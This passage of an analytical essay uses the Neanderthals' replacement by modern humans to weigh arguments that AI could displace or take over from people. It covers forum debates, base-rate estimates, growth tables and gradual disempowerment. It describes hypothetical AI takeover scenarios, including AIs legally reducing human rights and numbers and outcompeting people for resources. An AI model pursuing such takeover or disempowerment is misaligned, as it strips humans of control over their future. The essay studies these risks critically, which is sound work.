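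Grunewald's reply is strongest where it doesn't depend on violence. Barnett's argument is about the cost of war, but modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals just by eating the same game, without anyone planning a conquest. Grunewald's reply is weaker on trade. Nobody has good evidence that the two groups traded, and they had no courts or contracts, so we can't tell from their history whether trade and law would protect the weaker side. Grunewald also assumes that modern humans caused the extinction, which is likely but not established.

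Barnett was right to separate the claims, since one extinction can show that an outcome is possible but not that it is the default. Showing that it is the default would take many cases and a way to count those in which both groups survived. But his position on the first claim is inconsistent, because he said that the Neanderthals' extinction supports it and, in the same comment, called the evidence that they were less intelligent "rather weak". If that evidence is weak, the Neanderthals are not a clear example of a less intelligent population dying out.

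The two also had different outcomes in mind. Owen Cotton-Barratt pointed out that the advantages of a peaceful takeover are little comfort to anyone who objects to every kind of takeover. Barnett answered that if AIs lawfully acquired almost all the world's wealth, this would be much better than a violent takeover and not very bad in itself. Another participant imagined that the AIs might then decide that humans use too many resources, legally reduce their rights and then their numbers, and leave a small population in something like a nature reserve, in much the same position as gorillas.

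In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complained that people who predict disaster from AI have "no standard argument to respond to". The second-species argument has no standard form either. Carlsmith, Ngo and Yudkowsky would all accept some version of it, but a reply to one version may not answer the others.

### Engineered Neanderthals

In another discussion on the forum, a commenter used Neanderthals to question predictions that AI will wipe us out. The commenter imagined that scientists brought Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and made them part of our society, and that their numbers grew until they could defeat the rest of humanity if they all joined forces. Even if their values were quite different from ours, the commenter doubted that they would be likely to wipe us out, at least in the near to medium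 term. The commenter argued that anyone who predicted our extinction in this scenario should explain specifically how and why it would happen, and that people who predict extinction from AI should do the same.

One respondent objected that this confuses extinction with takeover. The respondent considered an AI takeover reasonably likely but thought extinction would probably not follow, and also said that a Neanderthal takeover wouldn't seem very bad anyway.

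The thought experiment shows that superior power alone doesn't make extinction likely. But its reassuring conclusion depends on two details. These Neanderthals live in our society and share our friends, jobs and laws, whereas the Neanderthals and modern humans of the Ice Age seem to have lived mostly apart. They are also human, so they would need the same air and food as we do, and would probably love their children and dislike cruelty for much the same reasons. That may be why the second writer wouldn't mind if they took over.

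An AI might share none of this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to have "strange, complicated desires". If they are right, comparing AI to engineered Neanderthals makes it seem far too friendly. But AIs learn from human writing, and their developers try to give them values that people can accept. If that works, an AI's desires could be closer to ours than its lack of a body suggests.

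## What the replacement implies about AI, and where the comparison fails

The best-supported lesson of the replacement is that one population can lose its land to another that has only a slight advantage and no plan to take over. If the same holds for AI, it could displace us without being hostile or vastly smarter than we are. But the Neanderthals' disappearance is a poor guide to how fast this could happen or how likely it is. People can also control AI in ways that Neanderthals could never control modern humans.

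### The size of the advantage

Most versions of the second-species argument assume a large gap in intelligence, but nobody has shown that one existed between modern humans and Neanderthals. Susan Peeters and Hub Zwart write that new discoveries make it harder to pinpoint how the two groups differed, yet researchers keep looking for a minimal difference. The modern human population had to grow only about 0.13% a year faster than the Neanderthal population, and migration or wider contacts could have made that difference.

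The kind of advantage matters more than its size. An AI that runs warehouses only slightly more cheaply than human managers might displace them, because firms that use it would grow at the expense of firms that don't. Modern humans lived near Neanderthals for tens of thousands of years before displacing them, so a long period in which people and AI get along would be weak evidence that AI will stay harmless, especially if its abilities keep improving.

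AIs can share skills far more easily than modern humans could, because a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025). But people can use an AI's knowledge themselves. Neanderthals may have copied a few tools from modern humans, but as far as we know they couldn't use a modern human's skills whenever they needed them.

People can also work out some things about a powerful AI in advance. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that physics limits how fast an AI's parts could exchange messages and that game theory predicts competition between them, whereas chimpanzees understand almost nothing of human politics or science. Neanderthals presumably had no warning of *Homo sapiens*. This is a real difference, but understanding an opponent's limits doesn't always help, as when a chess player who knows all the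 rules still loses to a good computer.

### Why the slow pace does not carry over

A 10,000-fold change in the ratio of modern humans to Neanderthals, from 1:100 to 100:1, takes 13.3 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at different growth rates. The last two rows use one-year growth figures for the world's AI computing capacity and its capacity to run AI agents, which the research group Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026. In both rows, the human population is held constant because it grows by less than 1% a year.

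| Growth of the ratio | One doubling | 10,000-fold change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% a year (a modest modern human advantage) | 231 years | 3,100 years |
| 3% a year (a very fast-growing human population) | 23 years | 310 years |
| Doubling every year | 1 year | 13 years |
| 2.6-fold a year (AI computing capacity) | 9 months | 10 years |
| 4.6-fold a year (capacity to run AI agents) | 5 months | 6 years |

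The replacement was slow partly because people reproduce slowly. Even with an overwhelming advantage, modern humans who relied on births alone would have needed about three centuries to replace archaic humans. We therefore can't infer much about how quickly AI could displace people from the thousands of years the replacement took, because AI's spread isn't limited by how quickly children are born and grow up.

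The last two rows aren't forecasts. People decide what most computing capacity does, so it is not a population of rivals. Its growth may also slow. Epoch AI reports that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage soon if current trends in computing continue.

Speed could help people as well as harm them. No Neanderthal could have noticed a change that took 100 generations. Anyone could notice one that took 13 years, but they would have much less time to do anything about it.

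### How often the less capable group dies out

Forecasters often begin with a *base rate*, the share of similar past cases (the *reference class*) in which something happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected many reference classes for AI. His estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined them.

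One of Freitas-Groff's classes is the arrival of a species much more intelligent than those already there. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. He also divides this figure by eight, the number of great ape species, because he knows of no extinctions caused by the others, and gets 6%. Dividing it by 450, the number of primate species, gives 0.1%. All three figures come from the same extinctions and differ only in whether the newcomer counts as a human, a great ape or a primate.

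A reader of the forum version of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* suggested in the comments using other kinds of human instead, because AI and humans might compete for more of the same resources than humans and elephants do. Freitas-Groff had looked into this and thought that *Homo sapiens* might have driven one of about 18 *Homo* species extinct, or 6%, but he considered the evidence too unclear to include. He left out groups that disappeared by interbreeding and relied on Raia and colleagues' study, which attributes most of the extinctions to climate.

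Most of the 18 species behind this 6% never met modern humans, so including them distorts the estimate of how dangerous meeting modern humans was. The evidence from Europe and Asia allows several other counts.

| What to count | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo* species of any date, with only Neanderthals as victims of modern humans | 1 of about 18 | 6% |
| Named groups that may have met modern humans, with only Neanderthals as victims | 1 of 4 | 25% |
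| Groups that certainly met modern humans, with only Neanderthals as victims | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Groups that certainly met modern humans and later disappeared for any reason | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Arrivals in or near Neanderthal territory that led to lasting replacement (Skhul and Qafzeh, Bacho Kiro, Ranis, the Aurignacian) | 1 of 4 | 25% |

The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to a group that has already met its rival, but two cases are far too few to estimate a rate. An outcome seen in one of two cases is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The newcomers were also always modern humans, so the results may reflect traits of our own species more than those of capable newcomers in general.

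The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller draws a much darker conclusion from the same record. In a comment on kpurens's *Paleontological study of extinctions supports AI as a existential threat to humanity*, he writes that we "out-competed, displaced, and extinguished" every other highly social ape with a brain above about 400 cm³ since our lineage split from the chimpanzees'. He says Neanderthals survive only as "ghosts" in our chromosomes. If AI starts to compete with us ecologically, he expects us to go extinct, as *Ardipithecus*, *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* did.

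But those three died out long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so modern humans can't have killed them off. Earlier members of our lineage might have, though Miller gives no evidence of it. He and Freitas-Groff both count species that modern humans never met, but Miller treats them as victims of our lineage, while Freitas-Groff treats them as cases in which modern humans did no harm. This is largely why Miller gets nearly 100% and Freitas-Groff gets 6%.

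The post Miller was answering is more hopeful. It suggests that people who develop alongside AI might be safer, just as large animals fared better in Africa, where they had evolved alongside humans. But those animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt, while AI changes every few months.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with cases that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which cases someone must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also means that neither the 6% nor the 100% measures the danger from AI.

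### What AI needs, and who controls it

Modern humans and Neanderthals hunted the same animals. AI doesn't need food, so it would compete with people mainly for energy, land and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AIs could bid up the price of these until many people couldn't afford necessities, even in a booming economy. The competition has barely started, but it could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024.

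Competition wouldn't have to end in extinction. Freitas-Groff doubts that competitive exclusion has much empirical support, and even in the equations, two populations can coexist if their needs differ enough. *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that an AI with goals unlike ours would be more likely to cooperate with us or avoid us than to wipe us out. But avoidance might not keep us safe. Neanderthals and modern humans seem to have mostly kept apart, and a group can starve its neighbours without meeting them if it takes the food they need.

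For now, AI also depends on people in a way that modern humans never depended on Neanderthals. People mine the metals, make the chips and keep the power stations running. In the competition equations, *b* measures how much each resident reduces the newcomers' resources. For AI it is currently negative, because human work increases the number of AIs the world can support. An AI that wiped us out today would soon stop working. This dependence would no longer protect us once machines could do all that work.

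The biggest difference is that people make AI. Neanderthals could not shape what modern humans wanted, whereas developers can choose an AI's training, test it before release and retrain it if it misbehaves. Freitas-Groff says his figures based on other species might be too high, partly because humans design AI. Dogs are a closer precedent for this kind of control, because people bred them from wolves and favoured the ones they could live with. But dogs never became better than people at planning, and developers' methods for shaping what an AI wants are still unreliable.

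People also own AI, though very few own much of it. Five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A central question in the debate about gradual disempowerment is whether ownership would protect everyone else.

### Displacement without a plan

No one seems to have planned the Neanderthals' disappearance, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could also lose control of their future without anyone planning it. Economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour. If AI did that work instead, firms and governments would have less reason to look after people, and any firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to firms that didn't. Companies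 that grew rich by replacing workers could then use their money to influence laws and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs. Only the second resembles what competition for food may have done to Neanderthals. David Duvenaud, a co-author, warns that AI could quietly outcompete people while developers concentrate on preventing a sudden takeover, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*.

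The comparison with Neanderthals holds for motives, since neither outcome requires anyone to want it. It is weaker on mechanism. Modern humans could hunt reindeer without paying or asking anyone, but in a society with property rights an AI would need money or permission to get resources. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions why AIs would own anything. If people own the machines, the income goes to people even when nobody earns a wage, and governments can tax whatever AIs do earn. The essay therefore expects a few people to become extremely powerful. It guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AIs with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AIs that broadly do what their makers intend.

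This is a strong objection, but even a small exception could matter. Suppose AIs controlled 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grew 10 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. By the same arithmetic as for the two human populations, they would control 99% after about 92 years. The objection also offers little reassurance to people who own no machines, because they could end up just as powerless whether AIs or a few billionaires control the economy.

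Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people organising against their own decline. This ability to organise is a major difference from the Ice Age, because Neanderthals had no way to coordinate across Europe, whereas people already argue about AI in public and can pass laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI's influence on politics and culture to weaken such resistance. Jedlička is probably right that people will resist, but he thinks the struggle could itself become a severe social conflict before the most advanced AI arrives.

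### Merging as a way to survive

Neanderthals are a discouraging precedent for people who hope that humanity will survive by merging with AI, for instance through brain implants. Some Neanderthals interbred with modern humans, but only about 2% of the DNA of most people outside Africa comes from them, and no Neanderthal community survived.

Homo sapiens outnumbered Neanderthals, and after the two interbred, natural selection removed much of the Neanderthal DNA but favoured a few useful variants. If people merged with far more numerous AIs, the human traits that lasted might likewise be the most useful ones rather than the ones we value most.

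But AIs and people can't have children together, so any merging would have to involve knowledge and values, or devices attached to human brains. AI starts from a much better position than modern humans did, because language models learn mainly from human writing. Most of what they know comes from us, whereas modern humans got 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals.

That share could shrink. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI-made writing and pictures end up in later AIs' training data, and may increasingly suit AIs rather than people. If each generation of models replaced a fifth of what it had inherited from people with machine-made material, about a third of the human material would be left after five generations and about a tenth after ten. Unlike Neanderthals, people can choose what to pass on, as long as they still control the training.

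### Neanderthals as a mirror

The historian Peter Sahlins argues in *News reports tweaked the science to speak to contemporary anxieties* (2026), an excerpt from his book, that theories of Neanderthal extinction often reflect the fears of the people who propose or report them. This is a reason to be wary of any lesson drawn from Neanderthals. In Popular Archeology's *Ancient DNA in the Neanderthal Mirror*, he calls the story of brainier, better-armed newcomers conquering the natives a "colonial fable" and traces it to the late nineteenth century. Later versions reflect other worries. KPBS's *What Drove Neanderthals To Extinction?* (2015) introduces the anthropologist Pat Shipman's account of modern humans as the most invasive species ever by comparing us to pythons in the Everglades and cane toads in Australia.

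The AI version fits this pattern well, with machines as the clever newcomers and us as the natives. A theory can suit the fears of its time and still be true. The cold phases recorded in Romanian stalagmites happened, whatever people now think about climate change. But fear can affect which explanation people repeat, and writers on AI usually choose superior intelligence, although the evidence for it is no better than the evidence for larger populations or wider networks.
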